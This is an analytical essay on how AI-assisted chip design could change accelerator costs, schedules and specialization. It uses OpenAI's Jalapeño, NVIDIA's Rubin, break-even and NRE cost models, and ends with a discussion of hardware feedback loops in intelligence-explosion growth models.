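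The results per watt use each chip's rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño and 1,200 or 1,400 for the GPUs. Shan and colleagues put a system of 128 Jalapeño chips at about 160 kilowatts, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip, while a GB200 rack uses about 1.74 kilowatts per GPU. With these system-level figures, Jalapeño's advantage per watt on GPT-OSS shrinks from 1.9 times to about 1.5 times. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip*, however, all the published results come from the first version of the silicon, and the revised version should do better.

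The newer node explains a good part of the remaining advantage. N3's claimed power saving over N5 means 1.33 to 1.43 times as much work per watt. If the whole chip improved that much, the node would account for most of Jalapeño's advantage over the GB300 at peak throughput, leaving a factor of only 1.05 to 1.28. The node probably contributes less than that, because memory and network links also use power and gain less from a new node.

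HBM4 helps more with response speed. It gives each Jalapeño package 15.4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, compared with 8 for a GB300 GPU. That could explain roughly half of the gain in top output speed (on a logarithmic scale), if the systems used similar numbers of chips. The rest probably comes from the architecture and software. Each group of cores has memory close by, so data travels a shorter distance. OpenAI's designers also tried to remove the fixed delays that GPUs normally hide by processing many requests together.

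Jalapeño also benefits from a narrower workload. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* lists it at 13.4 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second and 3.4 quadrillion 8-bit ones, a quarter as many, whereas Blackwell runs 8-bit operations at half its 4-bit speed. NVIDIA has to serve customers who train models, and Tom's Hardware doubts that Jalapeño's 4-bit format is precise enough for training.

Rubin is a fairer comparison, as Shan and colleagues point out, because it also uses HBM4 and the N3P node. For each watt of rated power, Jalapeño does about 19 trillion 4-bit operations per second and Rubin 15 to 19 trillion, depending on its power setting. So Jalapeño has little or no advantage in arithmetic. But it has about twice as much memory bandwidth per watt, because OpenAI put six memory stacks beside a single compute die. Architects choose this balance between memory and arithmetic early in a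 project.

In the tests, Jalapeño produced more output per megawatt than Rubin had in July and about as much per dollar. Rubin was using speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together, but Jalapeño was not yet using it. Shan and colleagues say this technique typically cuts the cost per token by a factor of three to five. However, the Rubin results came from an engineering sample at the cloud company CoreWeave, and both systems' software was immature.

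According to Ibarra and colleagues, Rubin does about twice as much work per megawatt as the GB300 at ordinary response speeds and about four times as much at higher speeds. Any good chip of Jalapeño's generation would therefore have part of its advantage over Blackwell.

### Better ideas and better execution

Smaller number formats, matrix instructions and local memory are architectural ideas. Execution means building a given architecture well, for example by placing circuits closer together, speeding up the slowest signals and turning off idle parts. AI optimization has its clearest results in execution because electronic design automation (EDA) tools can score a layout automatically.

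Those results are useful but modest. If Jalapeño's vector and matrix units fill half of the die, cutting their area by 8–10% with AI shrinks the whole die by 4–5%. OpenAI also told Shan and colleagues that the AI-assisted blocks had better timing and power use than the first versions, but didn't give figures. The revised chip's estimated 25% gain in performance per watt suggests that a team can gain much more without changing the node or the basic architecture. OpenAI hasn't said how much of that gain came from AI, and its engineers could also learn from the first manufactured chip.

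At the historical rate of 40% a year, a 5% gain in efficiency equals less than two months of progress, and a 25% gain equals about eight months. Better execution of any one architecture also has a limit, since a layout already close to the best possible can't improve much.

Fuchs and Wentzlaff found that the first GPU architectures on a new node generally had a lower specialization return than the last ones on the old node, and that returns recovered as designers gained experience. Execution might therefore matter more early in a node's life. If AI helped engineers use a new node well from the first chip, customers would get the gains that came with that experience a generation earlier.

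### How much more design labor would help

Dally said in Singapore that designing a new GPU takes about 3,000 person-years, or 1,000 engineers working for three years. Very little of that work goes into the central calculation. For a chip that Dally built with a student to compare DNA sequences, the core was simple enough to write in an afternoon. The hard part was everything around it, including the memory system, the on-chip network and the general-purpose processors. AI that did this surrounding work cheaply would let architects try many more ideas in complete chips.

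Architects already automate some of the search. NVIDIA's researchers used MAGNet, a tool that generates accelerator designs from a set of parameters, to compare orders for moving data through a chip. That work led to the efficient test chip. AI agents could extend such searches to design choices that nobody has expressed as parameters.

The history of sparsity is less encouraging. Dally and a colleague showed in 2015 that most of a neural network's connections could be removed without losing accuracy. Dally then spent four or five years looking for a way to use this in hardware, and says several of the published attempts were bad ideas. More labor would probably have shortened that search. But once NVIDIA shipped a version that worked, AI developers didn't want to retrain their models to use it. Developers also won't want to use a smaller number format if it makes their models less accurate,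 and only experiments on models can show whether it does.

Suppose process nodes add 17% a year to performance per watt and design adds 20%, for a total of about 40%. If AI doubled the rate of design progress and nodes continued as before, the total would be about 68% a year. That assumes labor limits all design progress equally. If labor limits only half of it, the total would be about 54%.

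## Whether cheaper design leads to more specialized chips

The largest gain in Bitcoin mining came from replacing ordinary processors with specialized chips. Many other tasks still run on general-purpose chips because too few people need a specialized one to repay its design cost. If AI makes design much cheaper, specialized chips could be made for more of these tasks.

### What a new design costs

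A company pays a chip's NRE cost once, whether it makes a thousand chips or a million. *Moonwalk* (Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) models this cost for data-center chips. It estimates a total of $3.3 million for a simple deep-learning chip at 40 nm and $8.6 million at 16 nm. The first two columns below use the paper's prices and working hours to calculate each part of the cost. The third is an assumed budget for a large accelerator at 3 nm.

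| Cost, in millions of dollars | 40 nm | 16 nm | 3 nm (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware engineers' pay | 0.67 | 0.88 | 150 |
| Design-tool licenses | 0.41 | 0.72 | 30 |
| Licensed circuit blocks | 0.65 | 1.05 | 40 |
| Masks | 1.25 | 5.70 | 60 |
| Test chips, package and board design | 0.14 | 0.14 | 20 |
| Software | 0.14 | 0.14 | 100 |
| Total | 3.26 | 8.6 | 400 |

The 3 nm budget pays for about 500 person-years of hardware work and 330 of software, at $300,000 per person-year. It also covers a full mask set and one metal-only respin. *Moonwalk* leaves out respins and test chips, so its totals are somewhat low.

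Its pay figures are also from 2016, when a logic designer in San Diego earned about $115,000 a year. A recent Anthropic job advertisement offers chip engineers $320,000 to $485,000, according to 卜 in *Anthropic确认组建自研AI芯片团队*. If pay tripled and nothing else changed, labor would make up half of the 40 nm total instead of a quarter.

Design tools can cost more than the people using them. *Moonwalk* puts the monthly cost of a physical design software license at $20,000 and that of the engineer who uses it at about $13,000, including benefits. AI agents that replace engineers still need these tools and may run them far more often, so companies could spend more on licenses even as they spend less on engineers.

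The most expensive licensed blocks are usually the circuits that drive fast links to memory and other chips. Khazraee and colleagues price one such block at about $775,000 at 16 nm. AI could probably write the digital controllers for these circuits, but the circuits themselves are partly analog, and customers pay for versions that already work in manufactured chips.

### Why the published totals are disputed

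The best-known estimates are much higher. International Business Strategies (IBS), a consulting firm, estimates that a fairly large 2 nm chip costs $725 million to design, including about $314 million for software and $154 million for verification, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*. VBsemi, a component vendor, lists design costs of $249 million at 7 nm and $581 million at 3 nm.

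People quote these numbers loosely. In June 2025, TrendForce's *TSMC’s 2nm Wafers Rumored to Soar to $30K Per Unit* (2025) gave $725 million as the cost of developing one 2 nm chip. The next day, TechNode's *TSMC nears 2nm rollout with per wafer prices climbing to 30000* (2025) cited the same Taiwanese newspaper but described the $725 million as the cost of taking the whole 2 nm process from research to mass production. TechNode's description can't be right, because a single fab costs many times as much.

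SemiAnalysis rejects the high estimates because the startups it worked with built 7 nm chips for a fifth to a third of the published figure. Earlier estimates also differed from reported costs. Sperling (2014) reported projections of up to $300 million for a leading-edge chip, but found that companies were keeping costs well below that, largely by reusing earlier work. Ten years earlier, a Texas Instruments executive said the usual figure of $20 million per product was misleading because a complex new architecture cost about $100 million in total (LaPedus 2004, *Design costs for complex chip architectures reaching $100 million*).

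Estimates of design cost differ largely because they count different things. The cost of the first chip in a family includes architecture and software that later chips reuse. Semico Research estimated, according to CDRinfo, that the cost of repeated complex designs at the 45 nm node would fall by 12.7% a year. The highest totals are plausible for a flagship product. At $300,000 per person-year, the 3,000 person-years that Dally gives for a new NVIDIA GPU would cost $900 million. A startup that licenses most of its blocks might spend a tenth as much.

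*Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia, puts the cost of a 3 nm design at $600–650 million, 50–70% of it labor, without giving a source. Sequoia invested in Ricursive, a startup that wants to automate chip design, and a high figure makes the startup's market look bigger. The 3 nm budget assumed above is lower, but its labor share, 62.5%, falls within Sequoia's range.

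### The break-even volume

A custom chip pays for itself when the savings on each unit add up to the NRE cost:

break-even volume = F / (p − c)

F is the NRE cost, p is the price of the general-purpose chips that would do the same work as one custom chip, and c is the cost of manufacturing, packaging and testing one custom chip. The prices below are invented, and c is half of p in both cases.

| | 40 nm chip | 3 nm accelerator |
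|---|---|---|
| General-purpose alternative | $80 | $30,000 |
| Custom chip | $40 | $15,000 |
| Break-even volume today | 82,000 | 27,000 |
| Hardware labor costs a tenth as much | 66,000 | 18,000 |
| Hardware and software labor cost a tenth as much | 63,000 | 12,000 |

At 40 nm, making hardware labor ten times cheaper lowers the break-even volume by less than a fifth, because masks and licensed blocks already cost more than the engineers. At 3 nm, the same change lowers the volume by a third, and software becomes the largest cost. If software labor also gets cheaper, masks become the largest cost, at about a third of the remaining total.

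Cheaper design doesn't change the decision for the biggest buyers. Microsoft has sought capacity for more than 300,000 Maia chips in 2027, over ten times the break-even volume at today's costs. Cheaper design matters more to companies just below the threshold. At $30,000 per GPU, the 3 nm accelerator breaks even today for a company that would otherwise spend $800 million on GPUs for the same work. If hardware and software labor were cheap, that threshold would fall to $350 million.

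Nobody knows how many companies lie between those two figures. If halving the threshold doubled the number of companies above it, the number that could justify such a chip would rise about 2.3-fold, which is a large increase but far smaller than the tenfold fall in labor costs.

Khazraee and colleagues use a similar test, which they call the two-for-two rule. A custom chip at least breaks even if the existing computing bill is more than twice the NRE cost and the chip at least halves the cost per operation. The $800 million threshold is twice the assumed $400 million.

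### Choosing a process node by total cost

A company can also cut its NRE cost by using an older node. *Moonwalk* adds the NRE cost to the cost of buying, housing and powering the servers, then picks the node with the lowest total. For the deep-learning chip, the result depends on how much the same work would cost on GPUs:

| Node | NRE cost | Server cost relative to GPUs | Cheapest when the GPU bill would be |
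|---|---|---|---|
| 40 nm | $3.3 million | 0.57% | $3 million to $326 million |
| 28 nm | $4.3 million | 0.25% | $326 million to $2.9 billion |
| 16 nm | $8.6 million | 0.10% | Above $2.9 billion |

For a $100 million GPU bill, the 40 nm chip costs $3.3 million to develop and about $0.6 million to run. The 16 nm chip would save less than half a million dollars on servers but cost $5.3 million more to develop. The paper's subtitle, "accelerators will use old silicon", follows from results like this.

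Cheaper engineering labor hardly changes the choice of node. If all engineers' pay in the model fell by 90%, the boundary between 40 and 28 nm would stay at about $326 million, and the one between 28 and 16 nm would drop only from $2.9 billion to $2.7 billion. Moving to a newer node mainly raises the cost of masks and licensed blocks, so cheaper labor saves nearly the same amount at each node. The effect is probably larger at today's leading nodes, since Ning and colleagues expect physical design effort to keep rising exponentially.

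The enormous advantage over GPUs reported in *Moonwalk* is out of date. The paper compares its chips with NVIDIA's K20X from 2012, and NVIDIA has since built much of the same specialization into its GPUs. Chips made on an old node therefore can't compete for mainstream AI in data centers, but they may still suit tasks for which nobody sells a good chip.

Newer nodes may also have stopped making transistors cheaper. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* cites data from Milind Shah of Google showing that the cost per transistor has been flat or rising since 28 nm. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* finds that the cost per transistor rises at N2 and A16. SemiAnalysis argued in 2022 that transistors were still getting cheaper at 3 nm, but only for customers with large orders. All three views support using older nodes for small production runs.

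### The case for many more custom chips

Ricursive's founders, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, previously led Google's AlphaChip, an AI system that arranges blocks on a chip and was used for four generations of Google's TPUs. In the Sequoia podcast *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, they compare their plan with the rise of "fabless" companies such as NVIDIA, which could sell chips without owning a factory because TSMC manufactured chips for other companies. A "designless" company would outsource chip design too.

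They expect a "Cambrian explosion" of chips for uses such as hearing aids, augmented-reality glasses and computing in space, where general-purpose chips are too slow or use too much power. They also have in mind companies that spend heavily on inference but don't want to employ hundreds of chip designers. Mirhoseini limits the claim to workloads that run at "sufficient scale", that is, above the break-even volume.

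Architect Labs makes the same argument. According to *Architect Labs raises $24M for AI custom chip design* (Dina, 2026), the company's customers would bring a workload and receive a chip, without committing to one architecture for a decade. Its AI system produced Redwood's logic in under two weeks, though *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon* (Peddie, 2026) calls the project "a prototype and a projection".

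Cheap design could also let people try ideas that no company would pay a full team to explore. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) reports on Frostbite, an unusual processor designed by AI agents. In tests before manufacture, it did 4.59 times as much work per watt as a simple core that runs instructions in order, and 3.83 times as much on the 15 workloads without AI tuning.

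The comparison with TSMC holds only partly. Thousands of customers can share a design system, just as they share a fab, but each new design normally needs its own masks. Ricursive spent $32 million to develop Ripple-65B Preview, a public variant of the model behind its design platform (Ricursive Intelligence's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model*). That is less than the price of one 3 nm mask set, and the company can spread the cost over every chip it designs.

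Another startup, TYLsemi, also tries to share those costs by selling ready-made chiplets, which customers can combine with their own custom silicon instead of designing everything. TYLsemi believes this can cut development costs by almost half and development time by more than half, according to *Custom AI chip design startup TYLsemi launches with $43M in early-stage funding* (Wheatley, 2026). Customers still need a package that joins the chiplets, and advanced packaging is scarce.

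### Orders, software and obsolescence

Manufacturers prefer large orders. A standard lot of 25 wafers holds about 33,000 chips of 50 mm² each. The 40 nm chip breaks even after about two such lots, so a minimum order of one lot is no obstacle. But under that minimum, a company that needs only 5,000 chips would have to pay for more than six times as many.

At 3 nm, a break-even volume of 12,000 accelerators with one large die each needs only about 230 wafers. A commenter on SemiAnalysis' article guessed that the minimum for an independent chip was probably 10,000 wafers, even at 7 nm. Tesla has reportedly struggled to get N3 wafers, so small buyers are clearly in a weak position. Cheaper design would let more companies profit from orders that are too small to get much priority.

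Each incompatible chip needs its own software, which IBS estimates costs twice as much as verification. This cost is highest for companies that sell to the public, which gives them a reason to make one widely used chip rather than ten specialized ones.

AI methods also change faster than anyone can build chips. Ricursive's founders see this as a reason to speed up design, while skeptics see it as a reason to buy flexible GPUs. Faster design would help, but even with instant design, a chip like Jalapeño would need about 13 months from tapeout to first deployment, so its architects would still have to predict what models would look like more than a year later.

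Meanwhile, general-purpose chips keep improving. Suppose a company plans an accelerator that will do three times as much work per dollar as today's GPUs, while GPUs' performance per dollar keeps rising by 49% a year, the average Epoch AI reports. If design takes 12 months and the later stages take 13, GPUs will deliver 2.3 times today's performance per dollar by the time the chip arrives, and the chip's advantage will have shrunk to 1.3 times. GPUs will overtake it about eight months later.

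If AI cuts the design time to one month, the accelerator launches with a 1.9-times advantage and stays ahead for 19 months. The saving at launch rises from 23% of the GPU's price to 47%, which halves the break-even volume. In this example, shortening the design time does more to justify a custom chip than cutting hardware engineers' pay tenfold.

NVIDIA can use AI to design chips too. If GPUs improved by 68% a year instead of 49%, the quickly designed chip would still save 39% at launch, but GPUs would catch up within about a year.

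These limits are weakest for small chips in devices, which can use older nodes, where capacity is less scarce. Many of them also need neither HBM nor advanced packaging. Data-center accelerators compete for the scarcest supplies and for the workloads that GPU makers care about most. Cheaper design may therefore lead to many new device chips, while in data centers it mostly lets a few large companies make more variants of their chips.

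### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Good public counts of new chip designs are hard to find. The available signs suggest more activity, but they come mainly from large companies and investors. For example, Amazon's cloud division expanded its AI chip tapeouts in 2026.

Counting tapeouts can also overstate the number of different products. AMD's MI455X accelerator has 12 logic dies made on 2 nm and 3 nm nodes, according to Wong and colleagues, so it needed at least two tapeouts.

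Anthropic, the most notable newcomer, said on August 5, 2026 that it was building a team to design chips for Claude, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic builds custom AI chip team amid hardware shortages*. Wang (2026), in *Anthropic builds in-house chip design team*, links the decision to a shortage of processors, so cheap design wasn't the only motive and may not have been the main one. Anthropic plans to keep using chips from Amazon, Google, NVIDIA and AMD. 卜 relays a report that Anthropic has approached Samsung about manufacturing.

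By November the team had 15 people, who said that Claude was already speeding up their work (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic is using Claude to design its own AI chips* (2026)). At the advertised salaries, 15 engineers would cost about $10 million a year with benefits, a quarter of the price of a 3 nm mask set. If so few people can deliver a competitive accelerator, labor will have become a minor part of its cost. But Anthropic hasn't disclosed how far the design has progressed, and the team may grow or rely on a partner, as OpenAI did with Broadcom. In the job advertisement, Anthropic asks for people who have taken a chip into mass production, so it evidently still values experience that is hard to automate.

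Investors have put substantial money behind the idea. Ricursive had raised $335 million by January 2026, at a $4 billion valuation and with fewer than ten employees, according to Peddie's *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design*. With the $24 million for Architect Labs and $43 million for TYLsemi, the total is about $400 million, roughly the assumed NRE cost of a single 3 nm accelerator. This funding is evidence of what investors expect, but not of how many chips customers will order.

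Shared-wafer services, known as shuttles, already make small experiments cheaper. Tekmos' *Reducing the ASIC NRE* explains that a foundry divides a mask area of about 20 by 20 mm into squares, typically 5 by 5 mm, and sells them to different customers. Sixteen customers could then split one mask set, which at 3 nm would cost each about $2.5 million instead of $40 million. A 25 mm² square fits a test chip or a small device chip, but Jalapeño's compute die is more than 30 times as large. Shuttles could therefore help many more teams test AI-designed circuits, but a company that wants large volumes will normally still need its own masks.

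## Estimating the overall speedup

Every chip, specialized or not, must go through the same stages between tapeout and the data center. Adding up the durations from the earlier sections gives a schedule for estimating the effect of faster design.

### A baseline schedule

The schedule runs from the first architectural concept to large-scale deployment, when tens of thousands of accelerators are in use. It assumes a leading node such as N3, software that is ready when the chip is, and data centers that already have power.

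| Stage, in months | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design, from concept to tapeout | 18 | 24 | 36 |
| Masks, wafers and packaging for first silicon | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Bring-up and qualification | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Respins | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Production wafers and packaging | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Installation by customers | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 35 | 50 | 77 |

The high value for design is roughly the time NVIDIA took to design Rubin. The respin values are for one metal-only respin in the low case, one all-layer respin in the central case and two in the high case. Production takes three months if the company starts wafers before bring-up ends, and nine if it has to wait for capacity. For installation, the low and central values are the times large cloud companies took with Vera Rubin and Grace Blackwell, respectively. The high value is the four months a large customer took to put NVIDIA's H100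 into production, according to Meta's *The Need for Speed* (2025).

### Faster design, fewer respins and faster wafers

The next table shows the central schedule with faster design. Each column after the first set of results adds another improvement. Avoiding the respin saves six months. Cutting the time in the fab from four months to two then saves two months on first silicon and two on production.

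| Design becomes | Faster design alone | And one respin avoided | And time in the fab halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faster | 50 months (1.0×) | 44 (1.1×) | 40 (1.3×) |
| Twice as fast | 38 (1.3×) | 32 (1.6×) | 28 (1.8×) |
| Ten times as fast | 28 (1.8×) | 22 (2.2×) | 18 (2.7×) |
| Instant | 26 (1.9×) | 20 (2.5×) | 16 (3.1×) |

Doubling the speed of design makes the accelerator available a year earlier. Going from ten times as fast to instant design saves only another 2.4 months, less than half the time saved by avoiding one respin.

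Design may never get that fast, because engineers and AI agents both have to wait for tools. Zalcberg gives this in *AI tools* as one reason AI speeds up chip design less than software. A programmer can test a change within seconds, but a chip simulation may run overnight and synthesis (turning RTL into logic gates) may take half a day. If a project needs 100 overnight runs, each depending on the last, the runs take more than three months. But that would add less than a month to the 28 months in the table.

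The last column is the least certain. Hot lots can speed up samples but not a large production order, so the full saving requires a fab that is fast for every lot. Rapidus has promised such a fab but has not yet shown that it can deliver one. The software would also have to be ready within 16 to 18 months of the concept, so AI would have to shorten software development too.

The estimate depends most on the share of total time assumed to go to design. If design becomes ten times as fast, the speedup is 1.9 on the low schedule and 1.7 on the high one. These are close, even though the high schedule is more than twice as long, because design takes about half the time in both. Mixing the low and high columns changes the result much more. The speedup is only 1.4 for a company that spends 18 months on design and 41 on later stages, and 2.6 for one that spends 36 and 17.

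For a project starting now, a reasonable guess is that AI makes design two to three times as fast and sometimes prevents a respin. The project would then take 28 to 38 months instead of 50, a speedup of 1.3 to 1.8 times. This estimate is for a chip of fixed difficulty, and a more ambitious one would take longer.

### Checking the schedule against Jalapeño and Rubin

Jalapeño took about 12 months from concept to tapeout. Putting that into the central schedule gives these dates, in months from the concept:

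| Milestone | Schedule | Jalapeño |
|---|---|---|
| Tapeout | 12 | 12 |
| First silicon | 18 | 18 |
| Qualification complete | 30 | About 26 |
| Large-scale deployment | 38 | About 37 (planned) |

The totals agree closely, but partly by luck, because two differences from the schedule offset each other. OpenAI had its revised chip in the fab while engineers were still testing the first version, so the respin added much less than six months. If bring-up alone would have taken six months, the respin added only about two, and a perfect first chip would have saved only those two months. The planned production ramp, however, is slower than the schedule assumes. Jalapeño also isn't an independent test of the schedule, since its dates helped set the six months for first silicon, and its last date could still slip.

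Rubin took about 47 months from the start of development to shipments of more than 1,000 racks a month, close to the schedule's central total of 50. But only 14 of those months came after the reported tapeout in October 2025, compared with 26 in the schedule. Shan and colleagues specify that this date refers to the CoWoS design, so NVIDIA may have sent the compute die to TSMC earlier.

If the 14-month figure is right, design took 70% of Rubin's schedule, and making design ten times as fast would have made the whole schedule 2.7 times as fast. Faster design may therefore help NVIDIA more than it helps newcomers, because NVIDIA has already shortened the stages that AI design tools don't speed up.

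### Shorter intervals between chips

How often a company can release a chip depends on how many generations it has under way:

interval between chips = time per generation / number of generations under way

On the central schedule, a company needs about four chip generations under way at once to release one every year. If design becomes ten times as fast, the company needs only two or three to keep that pace. If it keeps four under way, it could release a chip about every seven months.

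Validation is the first obstacle. Bring-up and one respin keep the lab busy for about a year per chip, so at that pace the company needs at least two teams and two sets of test equipment. Testing also requires scarce hardware. Meta estimates the resources needed to introduce a new system by multiplying each task's duration by the number of servers it needs, then adding the results. Running more tests in parallel saves time only if there are enough early servers.

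Customers also need time to install each generation, and some have been slow. Meta put racks with NVIDIA's A100 into production about 20 months after the GPU became generally available, at a time when significantly different hardware came out every nine to 12 months. The pandemic had made parts hard to get, but Meta also blamed its own process. Hardware teams considered a system finished when it booted and passed its tests, even though researchers still couldn't run their training jobs on it reliably.

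For the H100, Meta let those users block a release until their workloads ran well. It asked teams for estimates without padding, kept one shared reserve of time, and mapped every task and its dependencies to find the critical path. Engineers ran real workloads on early samples within hours of receiving them. The delay fell to four months. It then fell to one month for a chip from Meta's own MTIA family, though Meta has more control over the release of its own chips than over NVIDIA's.

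Cutting the customer's time from 20 months to one saves nearly as much time as making design ten times as fast, and Meta credits better planning and earlier testing for the cut, rather than AI. For a customer that still takes 20 months, the central schedule becomes 68 months, and even instant design would make it only about 1.5 times as fast. Customers may also skip generations if new ones arrive too often. If a new generation came out every seven months and took four months to install, a customer would spend more than half its time introducing new hardware.

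Supply contracts set another limit. If wafers and HBM allow 300,000 accelerators a year, releasing two generations a year instead of one means 150,000 of each. With the $400 million NRE cost assumed earlier, the NRE cost per chip doubles from about $1,300 to $2,700. If hardware and software labor cost a tenth as much, NRE drops to $175 million, or about $1,200 per chip. Cheaper labor can therefore pay for the faster release schedule, but supply still limits total output to 300,000 accelerators a year.

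More frequent releases alone also give buyers only a small gain. With yearly releases, the newest chip on sale has been out for six months on average. With a release every seven months, the average is about three and a half months. If hardware improves by 40% a year in either case, buyers get chips that are about 7% better on average with the shorter cycle.

### Choosing the specification later

Shortening each chip's design time also lets architects wait longer before deciding what to build. When design takes 2.4 months instead of 24, they can start about 1.8 years later and still launch on the same date. If better design adds 20% a year to performance per watt, as estimated earlier, the later start improves it by a factor of about 1.4. This is a one-time gain, because each later chip benefits from the same late start.

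The benefit could be larger when AI models are changing quickly. Shan and colleagues point out that the balance of reading text, reusing stored results and generating new text has shifted a lot as chatbots gave way to reasoning models and then agents. Some systems use separate groups of chips for reading a prompt and generating the answer. Suppose a company builds equal numbers of both kinds, and reading then grows to three-quarters of the work. The reading chips become the bottleneck, and the system does only two-thirds of the work it could have done with the right mix.

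OpenAI avoided this risk by using identical Jalapeño chips for both jobs, which gives up some efficiency. A company that could choose its specification two years later would have less reason to accept that loss. In 2025, Brockman gave a related reason for OpenAI to build its own chip, saying it could put lessons from its models directly into the hardware. Those lessons are more useful if they are recent.

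However, even instant design would leave 26 months between tapeout and large-scale deployment on the central schedule, and the chip then has to stay useful for years. Late specification also works best when engineers start the design later rather than change the specification partway through. Late change requests helped delay Microsoft's Braga chip by six months. AI could make such changes safer if it can re-verify the whole design within days.

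### Could development cycles fall to a third?

*Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected* (Shibo Chen, 2026) gives one of the most optimistic specific forecasts. Chen, an architect at the AI chip company Tenstorrent, considers it credible that development cycles will shrink to one-third of their length, and expects many projects to take six to nine months. Chen argues that feedback is getting faster. Design problems that used to take weeks or even a quarter to fix now often take days. Chen also reports that the turnaround for test chips is starting to fall from months toward days, and that engineers can sometimes reproduce a fault on real hardware faster than in a long simulation.

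This is believable for the stages before tapeout. A third of the central estimate of 24 months is eight months, which is within Chen's range, and OpenAI took nine months from initial RTL. But it would shorten the whole schedule only from 50 months to 34, a speedup of about 1.5. Cutting the whole schedule to a third, or about 17 months, would require nearly everything assumed in the bottom right corner of the table. Manufactured test chips are also unlikely to arrive within days, since even Rapidus's first test lot took almost 13 days in a nearly empty fab. Chen may instead have FPGAs or similar hardware in mind. Chen also expects manufacturing capacity to become a constraint sooner as design speeds up, and the essay presents no project data.

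Zalcberg is more cautious about design as well. AI models learn programming from public code, but fewer than 7,000 of GitHub's 518 million repositories are tagged as Verilog or SystemVerilog, the main languages for RTL, and companies keep most commercial RTL private. Mistakes are also harder to fix in a manufactured chip than in released software. Zalcberg therefore recommended in 2026 that senior engineers supervise AI's first drafts, and judged that fully autonomous design tools were not ready for production.

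Zalcberg's point about training data is weaker than it was in the spring, because Architect Labs has since used AI to generate and test all of Redwood's logic. The point about mistakes in silicon still holds, and Redwood hasn't been manufactured yet.

Others doubt that faster design will matter much even if it happens. In Futurum's article on Jalapeño, Burke suggests that the supply of advanced packaging could limit deployment more than design ever did. That limit would affect the number of chips more than the computing each one adds.

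### Better chips, better AI and better chips again

Ricursive's founders expect AI and chip design to improve each other in a fast loop. Better chips make AI cheaper to train and run, and better AI then designs the next chips. Wong and colleagues call the idea the most exciting development their industry has seen in decades. OpenAI makes a similar claim about Jalapeño, saying the models it serves to users are helping to improve the hardware that will run later models.

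How fast such a loop can go depends on how long one trip around it takes. Ord (2026) calls this the generation time in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, and starts with a simple model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose AI does all the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI then runs twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on, which would fit infinitely many doublings into four years.

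This works only if the time per loop shrinks toward zero. Ord proves that if it can't go below some minimum, growth can still speed up for a while, but it can't become infinite in a finite time. If each loop also multiplies capability by the same factor, growth settles into a steady exponential:

yearly growth factor = g^(12/T)

Here g is the improvement per loop and T is the loop's length in months. If each loop doubles performance, performance grows 18% a year with a 50-month loop, 34% with a 28-month loop and 68% with a 16-month loop. These figures leave out progress from other sources and from overlapping generations.

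The central schedule can also replace Solomonoff's two-year doubling. If each generation of chips halves the design time of the next while the other 26 months stay fixed, five generations in a row take 177 months instead of 250. The sequence is only 1.4 times faster, even though design time falls from 24 months to 1.5.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concentrates on software because developers can put an improved AI system back to work on research almost immediately, while hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. Faster software progress would also improve the AI that designs chips, so the first gains in design speed are likely to come from better models on existing hardware, as they did for Jalapeño.

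Hardware still matters in economic models of this feedback. Tom Davidson of Forethought, which studies how advanced AI may change the world, has worked on several. His earlier model, published by Open Philanthropy, gave a median estimate of three years between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive work and AI that could do all of it. The model included an average delay of one year before a hardware improvement took effect, whether or not the improvement needed a new fab. After that delay, it could still take months or years to make enough of the new chips to matter.

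One year is close to Jalapeño's planned 13 months from tapeout to first deployment, but less than half the central schedule's 26 months from tapeout to large-scale deployment, and far less than the five to seven years TSMC gives for a new process node. Longer delays make software more important relative to hardware. They also support Negele's view that the time from tapeout to mass production helps determine how strongly computing progress feeds back on itself.

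A newer model, from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), includes feedback between several kinds of research, and from economic growth to research budgets. In this model, growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In one simple simulation, AI automates all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes mathematically infinite within six years. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary of this work in World Commerce Review, lists computing hardware among the sectors with diminishing returns. It also reports that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth.

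Those thresholds are surprisingly low, but the physical stages make an explosion within six years hard to achieve through hardware. Six years allows fewer than one and a half cycles on the central schedule, or about two and a half if design is ten times as fast. Adding fabs takes longer still, since a new one needs three to five years to build and ramp up. An explosion that fast would therefore have to come mostly from software, better use of existing chips, or AI that also shortens construction and manufacturing.

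### What would change the estimate

| Evidence to watch | Sign of a larger speedup | Sign of a smaller one |
|---|---|---|
| Concept to tapeout at an experienced company | Under nine months for a new architecture | Still over 18 months |
| First-silicon success in the 2028 Siemens survey | Back to 30% or more | Still near 5% |
| Tapeout to large-scale deployment | Under 18 months for a newcomer | More than 26 months |
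| Fab cycle time at a leading node | About 50 days in a busy fab | Still about four months |
| Customers' installation time | A month, even for new rack designs | Longer with each new rack |

For the first row, a new architecture from NVIDIA or Google would be a better test than OpenAI's second chip, which can reuse parts of Jalapeño. Even then, if design time stays at two years, engineers could be using AI to build chips that are much harder to design. In that case, performance per watt at a fixed number format should rise faster than its past rate of 40% a year.

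Because some respins are planned, a fall in the number of respins per chip would be better evidence than the survey's first-silicon success rate.

Ord suggests that AI developers report their generation times for training models. Chip companies could similarly publish the dates when they fixed each accelerator's specification, taped it out, received first silicon and had 10,000 chips in use. Almost no company publishes all four dates, which causes most of the uncertainty in the baseline schedule.
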